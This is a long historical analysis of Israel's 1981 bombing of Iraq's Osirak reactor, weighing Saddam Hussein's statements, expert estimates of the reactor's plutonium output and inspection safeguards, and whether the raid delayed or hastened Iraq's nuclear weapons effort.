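Saddam returned to the subject while speaking to senior colleagues on 27 March 1979, the day after Egypt and Israel signed their peace treaty. He was still formally second in the regime. He described a months-long war against Israel, fought alongside Syria and perhaps Jordan. Iraq would have to endure Israeli air attacks while it pressed "our Soviet friends" for help. "We only want one weapon," he said. Iraq would hold it back unless Israel attacked civilian targets in Iraq or Syria, and could then "take at our leisure each meter of land." He was ready to lose 50,000 men in twelve months. He expected the Americans to threaten an atomic attack once his troops overlooked the Sea of Galilee. The troops would then halt but not withdraw.

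In the passages that Woods and colleagues print from this meeting, Saddam never calls the weapon nuclear. The only atomic bomb he mentions is an American one. The editors, like Brands and Palkki, assume he meant a nuclear weapon. They are probably right, because the weapon has the same function as "the atom" in his lecture nine months earlier. But he hoped to get it from Moscow, and he did not mention Osirak. He said "not in the next five years," but the translation leaves it unclear whether he was postponing the whole war or only ruling out a quick armored attack.

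In another recording, made between September 1980 and November 1981, Saddam predicted that Iraq's enemies would attack it with an atomic bomb before 1985 or not at all. The editors suggest that he was hinting at when Iraq would have its own bomb. That fits Western newspapers' predictions, but the only reason Saddam gave was that the "structure" would have taken its final form by then, and he was talking about Iraq's development as a whole.

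### After the raid

Saddam discussed Begin's arguments with his advisers in a meeting that the editors date to about mid-June 1981. Begin had said that Iraq kept him awake for two years. Saddam attributed this to Iraq's scientific and social progress, not to "his claim of Iraq's production of an atomic bomb," and did not tell his advisers that Begin had guessed correctly. Then he asked what would happen to the Arabs if Israel used its own bombs to dictate terms to them. He called the destroyed reactor an important part of Iraq's scientific development.

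He went further in a talk from late 1981, predicting that Baghdad would one day suffer an atomic attack. He wanted gas masks supplied to the army and then sold in shops. His housing minister reported that Iraq had finished 35 shelters for 1,500 people each, and that 25,000 people had borrowed money to build shelters at home. Saddam said Iraq also needed a "deterrent capability," which he insisted was not a hostile act, because without one Israel would go on threatening Iraq and the other Arabs.

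This is probably the October meeting at which, according to the Wilson Center's summary, Saddam gave his reasons for pursuing nuclear weapons. He was less explicit in the published excerpts, where he spoke of deterrence and again dismissed Israel's fear of an Iraqi bomb. The Wilson Center's summary of *Revolutionary Command Council Meeting after the Baghdad Conference of 1979* also differs from the transcript. In the summary, the March 1979 group discusses the resolutions that expelled Egypt from the Arab League, but in the transcript the conference that expelled Egypt had not yet opened.

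Saddam also told his advisers in late 1981 that Iraq had asked friendly countries in early 1979 for "a type of weapon that will make Israel hesitate." This sounds like the request to Moscow that he had discussed in March 1979. At that time he wanted the weapon to protect an advancing army, but in 1981 he said its purpose had been to stop Israel from bombing Iraq's oil and industry. He may have changed his story after the raid, or wanted the weapon for both reasons all along.

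The main statements, in order, were these:

| Date | Speaker and audience | Content | Available to the public in June 1981? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Naim Haddad, to an Arab League meeting | The Arabs must get an atom bomb | Yes |
| 3 June 1978 | Saddam, to officers at al-Bakr University | The Arabs need "the atom" so that Israel cannot halt their armies with nuclear threats | No |
| 27 March 1979 | Saddam, to senior colleagues | A long war for land, with "one weapon" from Moscow to deter Israel | No |
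| January 1980 | Saddam, to an Arabic magazine | Iraq's aims are peaceful, and atomic weapons would endanger the region | Yes |
| 21 July 1980 | Saddam, to foreign journalists | Iraq has no bomb program, but its enemies will soon find it changed | Yes |
| 19 August 1980 | Saddam, at a Baghdad housing project | Destroying Tel Aviv with bombs would be better than a boycott | Yes |
| 4 October 1980 | Editorial in al-Jumhuriyah | Iran need not fear the reactor, which Begin calls a danger to Israel | Yes |
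| Late 1981 | Saddam, to his advisers | Iraq needs a deterrent against Israel and Iran | No |

### A bomb as cover for a conventional war

Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that Saddam saw nuclear weapons mainly as a means of coercion. He wanted to change the territorial order in the Middle East, and in their view his interest in the bomb "revolved around offensive objectives." In the plan they reconstruct from his speeches, Iraq's bomb would cancel out Israel's and force Israel to fight with conventional forces. The Arab states had more people and, Saddam believed, could bear more casualties, so a long war would favor them. They could then recover the Golan Heights and perhaps the West Bank, both of which Israel had occupied in 1967. Brands and Palkki do not argue that he planned to start a war by destroying an Israeli city.

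Saddam described what political scientists call the stability-instability paradox. If two enemies are each confident that the other will not use nuclear weapons, one of them may feel freer to start a smaller war.

Begin was therefore partly right. He said publicly that Iraq wanted atomic bombs to use against Israel, and Saddam did privately want one for a war with Israel. But Saddam said he would hold it in reserve as a threat while his armies fought. That plan would hardly have reassured an Israeli cabinet, because a government losing territory week after week might use its nuclear weapons whatever Saddam expected, and he had promised to retaliate if it did.

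Brands and Palkki recognize that Saddam had thought little of this through. He did not explain how Iraq would supply several divisions so far from home, or why Israel would treat an attack on the Golan as a limited one. Iraq has no border with Israel, so the plan also depended on Syria. Woods and colleagues note that talks on uniting Iraq and Syria were effectively dead by early 1979, and Saddam formally ended them after he became president that July. By June 1981 Iraq's army was tied down in a war with Iran, and Syria was supporting Iran, so Saddam could not have fought the war he had described even with a bomb.

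The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues against dismissing the scheme as fantasy, because poor preparation did not stop Saddam from invading Iran in 1980 or Kuwait in 1990. He may not have seen the scheme's flaws. Raad Hamdani, an officer who became one of his trusted subordinates, is quoted in the essay as recalling that Saddam said in many meetings that he could eliminate Israel. That claim goes further than the 1979 transcript, in which the war ends with the army halted near the Sea of Galilee. In September 1980, six days before he invaded Iran, Saddam told his advisers that if he commanded the Arabs' combined strength, he would demand only the land Israel had taken in 1967.

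Brands and Palkki treat the Gulf War as a partial test of their reading. Iraq had chemical weapons by then, but the 40 or so missiles it fired at Israel in January and February 1991 carried conventional warheads. Around the time of the first attack, Saddam was asked whether the missiles would be conventional. He said they would, and that Iraq would use "the other warheads" in return for whatever warheads Israel used. He was attacking with one kind of weapon while using another to deter escalation, much as he had proposed in 1978. But American and allied aircraft were already bombing Iraq, and he also wanted to draw Israel into the war. The episode is good evidence of how he thought about deterrence, but it does not show that he would have started a war with Israel once he had a nuclear bomb.

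### The case that he wanted it for defense

People who worked for Saddam mostly gave defensive reasons for his interest in a bomb. Tariq Aziz, one of his closest ministers, said that Saddam wanted to compete with powerful neighbors and thought nuclear weapons "necessary for Iraq to survive." Imad Khadduri, a nuclear scientist, recalled hearing in planning sessions, as Iranian rockets fell nearby, that the weapons were mainly a deterrent against Israel. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, thought Iran's nuclear program had prompted Iraq's. Another nuclear scientist, Asad al-Khafaji, believed Saddam would have used a bomb against Iran, the Gulf states or dissident Iraqis rather than against Israel.

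Cigar, who collected these accounts, thinks that Iraq's first motive was probably to deter Israel and a possible nuclear-armed Iran. Saddam's fear of attack seems to have been genuine, since Israel already had the bomb and his spending on shelters is hard to explain otherwise. But most of these witnesses were defending policies they had helped carry out, and deterrence was a more respectable purpose to claim than conquest. The scientists also knew more about the technical work than about how Saddam meant to use the results.

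Cigar accepts that Saddam also had an offensive purpose, which Cigar calls "aggressive deterrence," meaning a nuclear shield for a more assertive foreign policy. Brands and Palkki accept that Saddam also wanted protection and prestige. Both sides agree that he expected a bomb to deter Israel, but they differ over how much weight to give the war he hoped to fight once Israel was deterred. In the 1980s, Iraq's army wrote a manual on using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, which does not fit easily with the idea of a bomb kept only as a last resort.

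The offensive reading has better support for the years just before the raid, because Saddam himself explained how a bomb would help him take land. His clearest statements about deterring attacks on Iraq came after Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981. According to Cigar, nobody seems to have asked him about this after his capture in December 2003.

### Hostility, a wish, a plan and a program

The quotation Israel used seemed to prove in one sentence that Iraq hated Israel, wanted a bomb to use against it, and was building Osirak for that purpose. The authentic evidence for these claims varies widely in quality. Saddam's hostility was public and constant, and the 1978 lecture makes clear that he wanted a bomb. In March 1979 he described something less than a plan, with no date, no firm allies and no weapon. Whether Iraq had a weapons program before the raid depends on how organized an effort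 must be to count as one, and that question can't be answered from his speeches.

Many leaders hate a neighbor but never seek a bomb, and some who want a bomb never fund a program to build one. A speech can reveal hostility or a wish for a bomb, but a program requires budgets, staff and purchases, which a rival can look for even when the leader says nothing. Begin had some evidence of a program in Iraq's purchases of fuel and hot cells, and it supported his case better than the quotation did.

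Private speech is usually better evidence than public speech, because a leader has less reason to reassure foreigners when he thinks they cannot hear him. What Saddam said privately in 1979 contradicts the impression he gave journalists a year later. But he also had reason to sound warlike in front of his colleagues, because he was about to take over the presidency and wanted to lead the Arab world after Egypt had made peace. His lecture at al-Bakr University was not very private either, since he gave it to a roomful of officers. Woods and colleagues, who studied both his public and private statements, doubt that he thought he had a realistic chance of removing Israel, and write that probably nobody will ever know whether a bomb would have changed his mind.

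Saddam also told air force officers in July 1984 that repeatedly saying "I will bomb you" could achieve more than actually bombing someone. He was talking about chemical weapons in the war with Iran, but his reasoning explains why his public threats were a poor guide to what he would do. Because he believed threats worked, he had reason to make more of them than he intended to carry out.

### What Begin could have known

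In June 1981 an informed outsider could have known about Haddad's call for an Arab bomb, the speech about Tel Aviv, Iraq's refusal to make peace, and Saddam's denials. These were good reasons for suspicion, but they did not establish that Saddam had decided to build a bomb. In the American assessment of December 1980, analysts had concluded only that Iraq seemed to want the option. Begin later said that he had secret intelligence, but nobody can judge how much it added without knowing its contents. No published evidence suggests that Israel had heard of the 1978 lecture or the March 1979 meeting.

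Israel's supporters have since drawn on the captured records. *Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents*, an article from the Jerusalem policy institute JCFA, cites Brands and Palkki's finding that Saddam spoke of nuclear weapons as a key part of Iraqi strategy from 1978 until the raid. Brands and Palkki themselves write that Saddam makes the case for preventive action "far more persuasively" than Israeli officials could have done at the time. That is true of his ambitions, but the records cannot have informed a decision that Begin's cabinet took in October 1980, and they do not make the al-Thawra quotation genuine. They also leave a gap in Israel's case that the quotation had seemed to fill, because in the nuclear passages that Brands, Palkki and Woods quote from 1978 and 1979, Saddam says why he wants a bomb but not that he expects to get it from Osirak.

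## Whether the reactor could have made a bomb

If Saddam's words do not tie his wish for a bomb to Osirak, the evidence for a link has to come from the reactor itself. Israel's government said in its June 1981 announcement, reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), that the reactor was "designed to produce atomic bombs" behind a camouflage. Reiter quotes the Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri as claiming the opposite, that the French had designed it specifically to be unsuitable for making bombs. Osirak was a copy of a French research reactor at Saclay, near Paris, and like any reactor of its size it could have made some plutonium. The experts who testified in Washington that month disagreed about how much it could have made and who would have noticed.

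### How much plutonium

Warren Donnelly, the congressional researcher who examined the fallout claim, also wrote two notes on plutonium, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed. He estimated that the reactor could produce at most 20 kilograms a year. To produce that much, Iraq would probably have had to modify the core and the cooling system, then run the reactor for a year without a breakdown. A sophisticated weapon needs about 5 kilograms and a simple one about 15, so 20 kilograms would be enough for one to four bombs. Donnelly thought an all-out effort would more likely produce 6 to 10 kilograms. He guessed that ordinary research use would produce no more than one kilogram a year, so a first bomb would have taken 10 to 30 years.

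The State Department produced its own "high case," and Roger Richter, the former IAEA inspector, cited a study by a University of Maryland professor for the agency. Reiter collected several other estimates, including one the Iraqis made for themselves.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Donnelly, June 1981 | Up to 1 kg | Ordinary research use |
| Donnelly, June 1981 | 6 to 10 kg, at most 20 kg | All-out production |
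| State Department, June 1981 | 5 to 10 kg | All-out production, undetected |
| Maryland study cited by Richter | 17 to 24 kg | Full use of the reactor's capacity |
| Iraqi scientists, late 1979 | About 2 kg | Not stated |
| French estimate | About 4 kg | Not stated |
| Israeli estimate | About 8 kg | Not stated |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg, or up to 10 kg | Higher figure with uranium packed around the core |

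The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how Iraq would have run the reactor. Israel's figure falls in the middle of Donnelly's range for an all-out effort, so the two governments roughly agreed on the physics. But Israel's figure fits poorly with what Begin told reporters, because three to five bombs would have needed at least 15 to 25 kilograms of plutonium, or two to three years of production at the Israeli rate.

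Reiter's summary of Donnelly's work needs correcting because it makes the reactor look more harmless than Donnelly did. Reiter says the Congressional Research Service found that a single bomb would have taken 10 to 30 years "under the most likely circumstances." In the note that the senators printed, that range applies only to ordinary research use. For a reactor devoted to plutonium, Donnelly acknowledged that Iraq might in theory have had one sophisticated device within two years. He considered the necessary assumptions implausible but did not rule the case out.

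Accounts also disagree about whether the reactor's power was 40 or 70 megawatts. The French design could release 70 megawatts of heat, roughly a fortieth of what a large power station's reactor produces. According to Reiter, Osirak could have run only at 40, because it had a heavy-water moderator attached. (Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.) Plutonium output is roughly proportional to power, so if Donnelly's ceiling assumed 70 megawatts, as his description of the reactor suggests, it would drop to about 11 kilograms at 40.

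Richard Wilson, the Harvard physicist who visited the ruins, thought the reactor was unsuited to making enough plutonium for weapons and estimated that Iraq would need another nine years to develop one, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely*. The newspaper calls the facility Tammuz 2, which is usually the name of the small reactor that Israel left standing, but Wilson used it for the large one. He also found no indication that Iraq was seeking weapons, though he could learn little about that from a wrecked reactor.

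### What misuse would have looked like

Iraq could not have approached the higher figures discreetly. Uranium packed around a reactor's core gives off heat, so the operators would have needed bigger pumps and pipes. The reactor's controls would have sat in unusual positions, and its fuel consumption would have risen by perhaps half. The operators would then have had to remove the irradiated uranium in heavy shielded containers. Reiter estimates that one bomb would have required some 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in and out of the pool.

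Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the senators that the question of detection had two answers, "one is yes and the other is no." The IAEA's bookkeeping would not have caught Iraq if it had cheated cleverly, but people working at the site would have seen the extra cooling equipment and the containers. Kouts thought Iraq could evade occasional inspectors much more easily than the resident French staff, who could have watched what went in and out of the Italian laboratories even if Iraq had barred them from entering.

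The French had about 150 technicians assigned to the project when Israel struck, but their presence was not guaranteed. Senator Alan Cranston pointed out that the French had gone home for more than six months after Iraq's war with Iran began. Reiter replies that some stayed and kept access to the fuel, and that Iraq could not have operated the reactor without foreign technicians.

The French fuel was already highly enriched, so stealing it would have been simpler than making plutonium, but also easier to notice. Each reactor load contained 12 to 15 kilograms of uranium, and Donnelly estimated that one weapon would take two fresh loads. Even Richter accepted that inspectors would have found the fuel missing from the store. Without it, the reactor would soon have had to shut down. France also said it would make the fresh fuel radioactive enough to require handling by remote control. Iraq had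 received only about 12 kilograms before the raid. It planned to seize this fuel in 1990, as war over Kuwait approached.

### Richter and the reply to him

Richter telephoned Cranston from Vienna five days after the raid, resigned from the IAEA on 16 June and testified on the 19th. He had inspected reactors in Israel, India and several other countries, but had never been to Iraq. Neither had Kouts or the Los Alamos physicist Selden, who testified with him. A year earlier Richter had written to the American mission in Vienna that the evidence pointed to "an aggressive, coordinated program by Iraq" to develop a weapons capability within five years.

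Richter asked the senators to imagine themselves as inspectors. A government could refuse inspectors of any nationality, and since 1976 only Soviet and Hungarian citizens had inspected Iraq's facilities. They gave several weeks' notice and needed a visa. Richter expected three visits a year to Osirak, with no cameras between visits. Inspectors had no right to search for undeclared material, so they were kept out of the Italian laboratories, where Iraq had declared no material. An inspector, Richter said, would then go back to Vienna, fill in a standard report and try to forget that he had taken part in "a very misleading process."

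Richter's best evidence about Iraq's purpose was its purchase of about 100 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of natural uranium, from Portugal. When the committee's chairman asked what Iraq could want with so much, Kouts answered, "I cannot think of any" reason. The amount is odd even for a bomb program based on Osirak. In the State Department's high case, the reactor would have used 5 to 7 tons of uranium a year, so Iraq had bought more than a decade's supply. That suggests Iraq had larger plans, though it does not indicate which ones. Kouts would not have been surprised if some factions in Baghdad wanted the reactor for weapons while others wanted a research tool or a national showpiece. He compared such reactors to the unprofitable airlines that many countries run for prestige.

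Under questioning, Richter retreated from his highest numbers. He did not expect Iraq to use the reactor's full capacity, because the French might notice the changes to its cooling. He thought about one bomb a year was very likely, after Iraq had spent several years learning to separate plutonium.

The committee printed a reply headed "IAEA comments." It refers to "the Administration" and mentions that the text was shown to the IAEA, so American officials evidently wrote it and the agency confirmed the parts about its own plans. The officials agreed with Richter that the checks inspectors had made so far would not have been enough to catch secret plutonium production in a running reactor. But Osirak was not running, and the agency was preparing further measures, possibly including cameras, which it would have written into a detailed agreement for the site. Iraq's existing agreement already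 allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each French reactor, including some unannounced visits. The officials added that Iraq would violate the NPT if it used the Italian laboratories for nuclear material without declaring them.

That last answer does not address Richter's objection, because he assumed that Iraq would break its word. The others are better, but they describe what the IAEA could or would do rather than what it had done. Expectations of how often it would inspect varied widely. Donnelly expected monthly visits once the reactor started, while The Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor* warned that the overworked agency might visit as rarely as once a year. After the Gulf War, an article in the IAEA's bulletin described its inspections at Tuwaitha as twice yearly, though by then the site had no large reactor to inspect.

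There was also resistance inside the agency. Cranston read out an internal memo of 3 June 1981 in which a senior safeguards official predicted that governments "would laugh their heads off" if inspectors asked to look for secret installations. The State Department dismissed such papers as the preliminary views of a few individuals. In *Safeguards and Tamuz*, an article for the agency's bulletin that December, Gruemm wrote that the agency had foreseen detected diversions and false alarms, but not an attack like Israel's.

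Richter was right that inspectors at the time saw only what Iraq declared, and their later failure to detect enrichment work at Tuwaitha supports his complaint. He was less convincing about Osirak itself, because making plutonium there would have depended on French staff and fuel, which secret enrichment did not need.

### Who controlled the fuel

Reiter argues that France could have ended any misuse by stopping deliveries, and Donnelly's estimates support him. Donnelly expected Iraq to need five or six loads of fuel a year, so each would have lasted about two months. Even at his upper limit of 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, Iraq would have made at most 4 kilograms from each load, less than a sophisticated bomb requires. At the more probable rates, it would have made 1 or 2 kilograms. To make a bomb, Iraq would therefore have had to misuse several deliveries in a row while asking France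 for more fuel than its research could explain.

The protection would have weakened if Iraq had built up a reserve of fuel. Two unused loads would have contained enough uranium for a weapon, and several would have kept the reactor running after France stopped supplying it. The protection depended heavily on France keeping deliveries small and being willing to halt them.

Reiter thinks France would have acted. He cites its refusal to sell the gas-graphite reactor, its offer of Caramel, a less enriched fuel, and its signature of the NPT. But France did not join the treaty until 1992, so that does not support his case. The Caramel offer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because France gave way when Iraq refused the fuel and insisted on it only after the raid. Reiter accepts that nobody knows whether France would have insisted on Caramel if Osirak had survived. Still, The Independent reported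 in 2021 on documents that reveal secret French plans to keep Baghdad from getting nuclear weapons.

France had a reason to hesitate because Iraq had supplied more than 20 percent of its imported crude before the war with Iran. By December 1980 the share had fallen to 3.6 percent, which made it easier for France to be firm when the raid came, but a French government could hardly have counted on the war lasting.

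Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq could have expelled both the inspectors and the French. The Christian Science Monitor similarly wrote in June 1981 that Iraq might try to go on alone once it had the facilities or the fuel. Iraq had already kept inspectors away for some months after Iran's air attack, saying that the site was unsafe. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, but the episode showed how easily a war could give Iraq an excuse to keep inspectors out. Khadduri wrote that even if Iraq had thrown everyone out, the attempt would have failed because the supply of fresh fuel was limited. He had every reason to play down the danger, but the amount of fuel supports his claim for as long as Iraq held only about one load.

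The other reply is that Iraq could have copied the technology and built a second reactor in secret. An exact copy would have needed the same highly enriched fuel, which Iraq could not make, so its engineers would have had to choose a different type of reactor. Khidhir Hamza, the defector whose reliability other witnesses dispute, says Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor because the IAEA's restrictions were too tight. He implies that the plans existed by 1981. Reiter thinks Project 182, the reactor that Iraq later designed but never built, was probably a response to the bombing.

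Osirak could have helped such a project without producing any plutonium for a bomb. Donnelly wrote that its normal operation might have given Iraq trained engineers, laboratory experience with plutonium, and a center that would attract scientists from other Arab countries. This matches Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion that Iraq wanted Osirak mainly as a place to learn. Inspectors would have had no grounds to object to most of this work, and cutting off the fuel would not have erased what the engineers had learned. But a second reactor would have taken years to build.

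### The chamber under the reactor

On 11 June, Begin claimed that Iraq had a secret chamber for making nuclear weapons and accused France of helping to build it. He said Iraq had put the chamber underground to hide it from the IAEA, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin says raid destroyed secret installation, too*.

The French government called Begin's claim "a fantasy" the next day. Its foreign ministry suggested that he could only have meant the building for the neutron guides, which carried neutrons from the reactor to physics experiments and had no military use. Senator Claiborne Pell remarked that 4 meters, Israel's corrected figure for the depth, was not very far down for a building of that size.

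None of the experts on the Senate panel knew of a bomb factory under the reactor. Richter, who would have had the most reason to mention one, had seen no sign of it in the design information and guessed that Begin meant the transfer tunnel between the two reactors. Kouts thought the space under a reactor "an unlikely place to put" a bomb factory. Eklund gave the Security Council a different explanation, a vault for control-rod machinery. Nobody produced evidence that Iraq was hiding a weapons plant in any of these spaces.

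Reiter does mention a hall below the reactor, used for neutron experiments, as a place where Iraq could have made plutonium, though less efficiently than in the core. So Israeli intelligence may have had a real room in mind but misunderstood its purpose or depth. Begin had again presented a genuine reason for suspicion as proof.

### What a careful analyst could have said in June 1981

An analyst with access to this material could have been confident that Osirak was larger than Iraq's research required and that the yellowcake had no convincing civilian explanation. Selden and Kouts agreed that it ought to raise suspicions when a country at Iraq's level of development bought such equipment. But when asked whether Iraq intended to build weapons, Selden said that he did not know and that the evidence pointed both ways.

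Kouts estimated that Iraq would need about a year to make the material for one device and perhaps another year to put it into usable form, provided that it had already done the preparatory work. Turning the device into a weapon would then take an unknown amount of time. On this estimate, Iraq could not have had a bomb before the middle of 1983, even if the reactor had started in July 1981 and nobody had interfered. Begin's low figure of one year was therefore too short, and his high figure of three years was possible only if France kept delivering fuel to a reactor that French technicians could see was being misused.

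The IAEA had not finished planning the inspections, so the analyst could not have known how well they would work. Nor could the analyst have known how Mitterrand would treat the contract, and there was no public information on how much irradiated uranium the Italian hot cells could process. Those gaps were good reasons to press for cameras, access to the laboratories and small deliveries of less enriched fuel. But they did not make the reactor's start-up the last chance to prevent a bomb, because France would still have had to decide about every two months whether to send the next load of fuel.

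## Whether Iraq ended up nearer to a bomb or further from one

Scholars disagree over whether the raid delayed or accelerated an Iraqi bomb. Either claim compares Iraq's actual nuclear effort with the one it would have made if Israel had left Osirak standing, and records exist only for the first. In January 1991, when American and allied aircraft began bombing Iraq, its scientists had one centrifuge on a test stand, hundreds of grams of uranium from their electromagnetic machines that was too weakly enriched for a bomb, an unfinished bomb design, and a stock of highly enriched reactor fuel that they had planned to seize.

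The answer depends on what Iraq would have done without the raid, and writers often don't state their assumptions about that. Those who assume Iraq would have made bombs from Osirak's plutonium conclude that the raid caused a long delay, while those who assume it would have kept to the NPT conclude that the raid created the danger. It helps to consider the possibilities separately: the reactor might have run under inspection, Iraq might have cheated or left the treaty, or Saddam might have started a secret program even with Osirak intact.

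### If the reactor had run under inspection

If Iraq had used Osirak for ordinary research, the reactor would have contributed almost nothing to a bomb by 1991. Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service estimated in June 1981 that such use would take 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one weapon. That meant 1991 at the earliest, and inspectors would have been tracking the uranium that contained the plutonium.

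The reactor might also have run badly. Reiter cites the 2004 memoir of Mahdi Obeidi, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, who wrote that flaws in the aluminum pipes leading to the reactor would eventually have cost some $25 million to repair. Reiter thinks France might have switched the reactor to its less enriched Caramel fuel in any case, once that fuel was commercially available. Iraq could not have used Caramel as bomb material.

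French personnel were due to manage Osirak only through 1989. Unless the two governments had extended the contract, Iraqis would have been running the reactor with only periodic visits from the IAEA when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Saddam's government did plan that year to seize safeguarded fuel for a crash weapons program, and it would presumably have considered seizing whatever nuclear material a working Osirak held. Fuel from the reactor might not have helped much, because fuel from a running core is partly used up and so radioactive that Iraq would have had to process it by remote control. The French fuel in the actual crash program had never been in a working Osirak.

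### If Iraq had cheated or left the treaty

The estimates suggest Iraq could have had a bomb soonest by cheating without being caught. Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven told senators in June 1981 that Iraq would need about two years to make and prepare the material for one device, or until mid-1983 at the earliest. Reiter cites a 1983 estimate by an IAEA official that the reactor might produce one bomb's worth of plutonium every four years if Iraq evaded inspection. According to Ford, Begin's military and intelligence advisers thought the evidence pointed to 1985 at the earliest. Iraq could therefore have had enough plutonium for one bomb by about the mid-1980s, and for more than one by 1991, if its cheating went undetected.

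Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article is the fullest defense of the raid's effectiveness, assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than any estimate put before the Senate in 1981. But even at one of those lower estimates, Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb by 1991 if it had cheated for long enough.

To get enough plutonium for a bomb, Iraq would have had to produce it secretly at Osirak for years. Khidhir Hamza, the defector, gave different accounts of whether it could have done so. In a 1998 article written with David Albright, he claimed that the Iraqis believed they could remove undeclared uranium between inspections and defeat the cameras. In 2003 he told an interviewer, "It was difficult to cheat using that reactor," and added that it could have produced much less than a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Hamza is a poor witness on most things, but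 his second statement deserves more weight than the first because it went against the warnings about Iraq he was known for.

Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly would have been simpler, but Iraq would have lost its supply of French fuel before it had enough plutonium for a bomb. Saddam stayed in the treaty even in the months after the raid, when he had his best excuse to leave.

Iraq also needed more than plutonium to build a bomb. Reiter points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not fully worked out how to design the explosive lenses, the charges that squeeze a bomb's core evenly, or the initiator that supplies the first neutrons. Nor had they made a bomb small enough for an aircraft or missile. He concludes that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if nobody had bombed Osirak.

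Reiter's argument proves less than he thinks. Iraq did not start building its weapons design complex at Al Athir until August 1988, when it still had no fissile material of its own for a bomb. Scientists who expected to have plutonium by 1985 would have had good reason to begin earlier. But they would still have had to develop explosive lenses, since plutonium won't work in the simpler gun design that can be used with uranium. Reiter is probably right that if Iraq had cheated, it would have needed some years more than the plutonium estimates suggest, but we can't work out how many from the state of its design work in 1991.

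### If Iraq had started a secret program anyway

Even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, Saddam might well have ordered work on a bomb sooner or later. This may be the most likely of the three possibilities, though writers on both sides give it the least attention. Saddam had wanted a bomb since at least 1978. In Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's reading, Iraq meant to use Osirak to train for work at a later, uninspected reactor.

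Iraq's actual program is the best guide to how long a bomb would have taken. In 1990 Jafar Dhia Jafar, its chief scientist, expected a plant of 1,000 centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had material for one bomb and the capacity to make 10 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. (Reiter calls that half a bomb's worth "every other year," but on Albright's figures, which allow about 18 kilograms per bomb, it would be half a bomb's worth every year.) Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. The secret route would therefore have taken 12 to 14 years from Saddam's order in September 1981.

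If Saddam had given the same order in 1985, that pace would have produced a bomb in the late 1990s, and the raid would have brought the danger forward by about four years. But the pace was uneven, and little happened before 1987, when Hussein Kamil was taking over the weapons work and the war with Iran was nearing its end. If those two changes mattered more than the starting date, a program begun in 1985 might have reached much the same point by 1991. The claim that the raid accelerated Iraq's progress toward a bomb therefore depends, like the claim that it delayed it, on guesses about decisions Saddam never had to make.

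Project 182, the reactor Iraq designed after France declined to replace Osirak, is evidence against Tamsett's argument that Iraq could have built a hidden plutonium reactor with the money it spent on enrichment. According to Reiter, Iraq planned to copy a Canadian type that needs heavy water, but its research on making heavy water had not gone beyond reading the literature and some preliminary laboratory measurements. Its engineers also planned to salvage heat exchangers, pumps and generators from Osirak, parts that would have been in use there if Israel had not bombed it.

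According to the Iraq Survey Group's report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), Iraq turned to "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" both because of the raid and because it failed to rebuild or replace the reactor. If France had agreed to build another, Iraq might have put less into enrichment. The word "more" implies that some of Iraq's work was already hidden.

The table sets the main estimates beside what happened.

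| Version of events | Estimate and date | Iraq's likely position in January 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak runs under inspection | 10 to 30 years for one bomb's worth of plutonium (Donnelly, 1981) | No bomb, but a working reactor, perhaps without French staff |
| Iraq cheats and nobody stops it | Material by mid-1983 (Kouts, 1981), or one bomb's worth every four years (IAEA official, 1983) | Plutonium for one or more bombs, and possibly a weapon |
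| Iraq starts a secret program later | No direct estimate; the real one needed 12 to 14 years | No bomb, and probably less progress than in reality |
| Israel bombs Osirak, as happened | First bomb's material by 1993 or 1994 (Jafar, 1990), or enough for two bombs by 1995 (Albright) | No bomb, and a crash effort to use reactor fuel |

### The case that the raid bought time

The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman estimated the delay in the journal *International Security* in 1982. Even if Iraq obtained an identical reactor, he wrote in a passage that Ford quotes, "some 3 to 4 years will have been gained." He thought a replacement likely. His figure is the time Iraq would need to replace the reactor. France never rebuilt it, so by that measure the raid was more successful than he expected. But Iraq turned to enrichment, which his figure does not cover. In a book published the same year, Feldman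 also warned that the raid had given Arab governments more reason to speed up their own nuclear work.

Ford gives a higher estimate of the gain, "at least five to ten years" in his introduction and a decade in his conclusion. He calls the raid a "one-time good deal" for Israel because other governments learned from it to scatter and hide their facilities, so a second such strike would gain much less. That argument has held up well. His estimate of a decade is weaker, because it is roughly the interval between the raid and the Gulf War, and he does not consider how far Iraq would have got in that time with Osirak intact. Tamsett similarly takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked.

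Other defenders of the strike claim a longer delay. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it was as many as 15 years. A delay that long must include years after 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War and foreign inspectors were keeping Iraq from a bomb.

Tamsett's better argument is that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder route, uranium enrichment, which posed problems of supply, science and engineering that Iraq could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the raid started the covert program, but she agrees that the new route was slower. Reiter answers that Tamsett underrates how far Iraq got. During the 1980s Iraq bought a German flash X-ray machine and a Japanese streak camera, both useful for studying explosions, as well as West German centrifuge technology. Tamsett also cites a 1983 CIA assessment that Iraq's weapons program depended critically on a foreign reactor.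 Reiter points out that the CIA's analysts were discussing the plutonium route, and Iraq was by then looking for another.

Both men can be right about the technology, because although enrichment was slower than making plutonium in an unmonitored reactor, Osirak was monitored.

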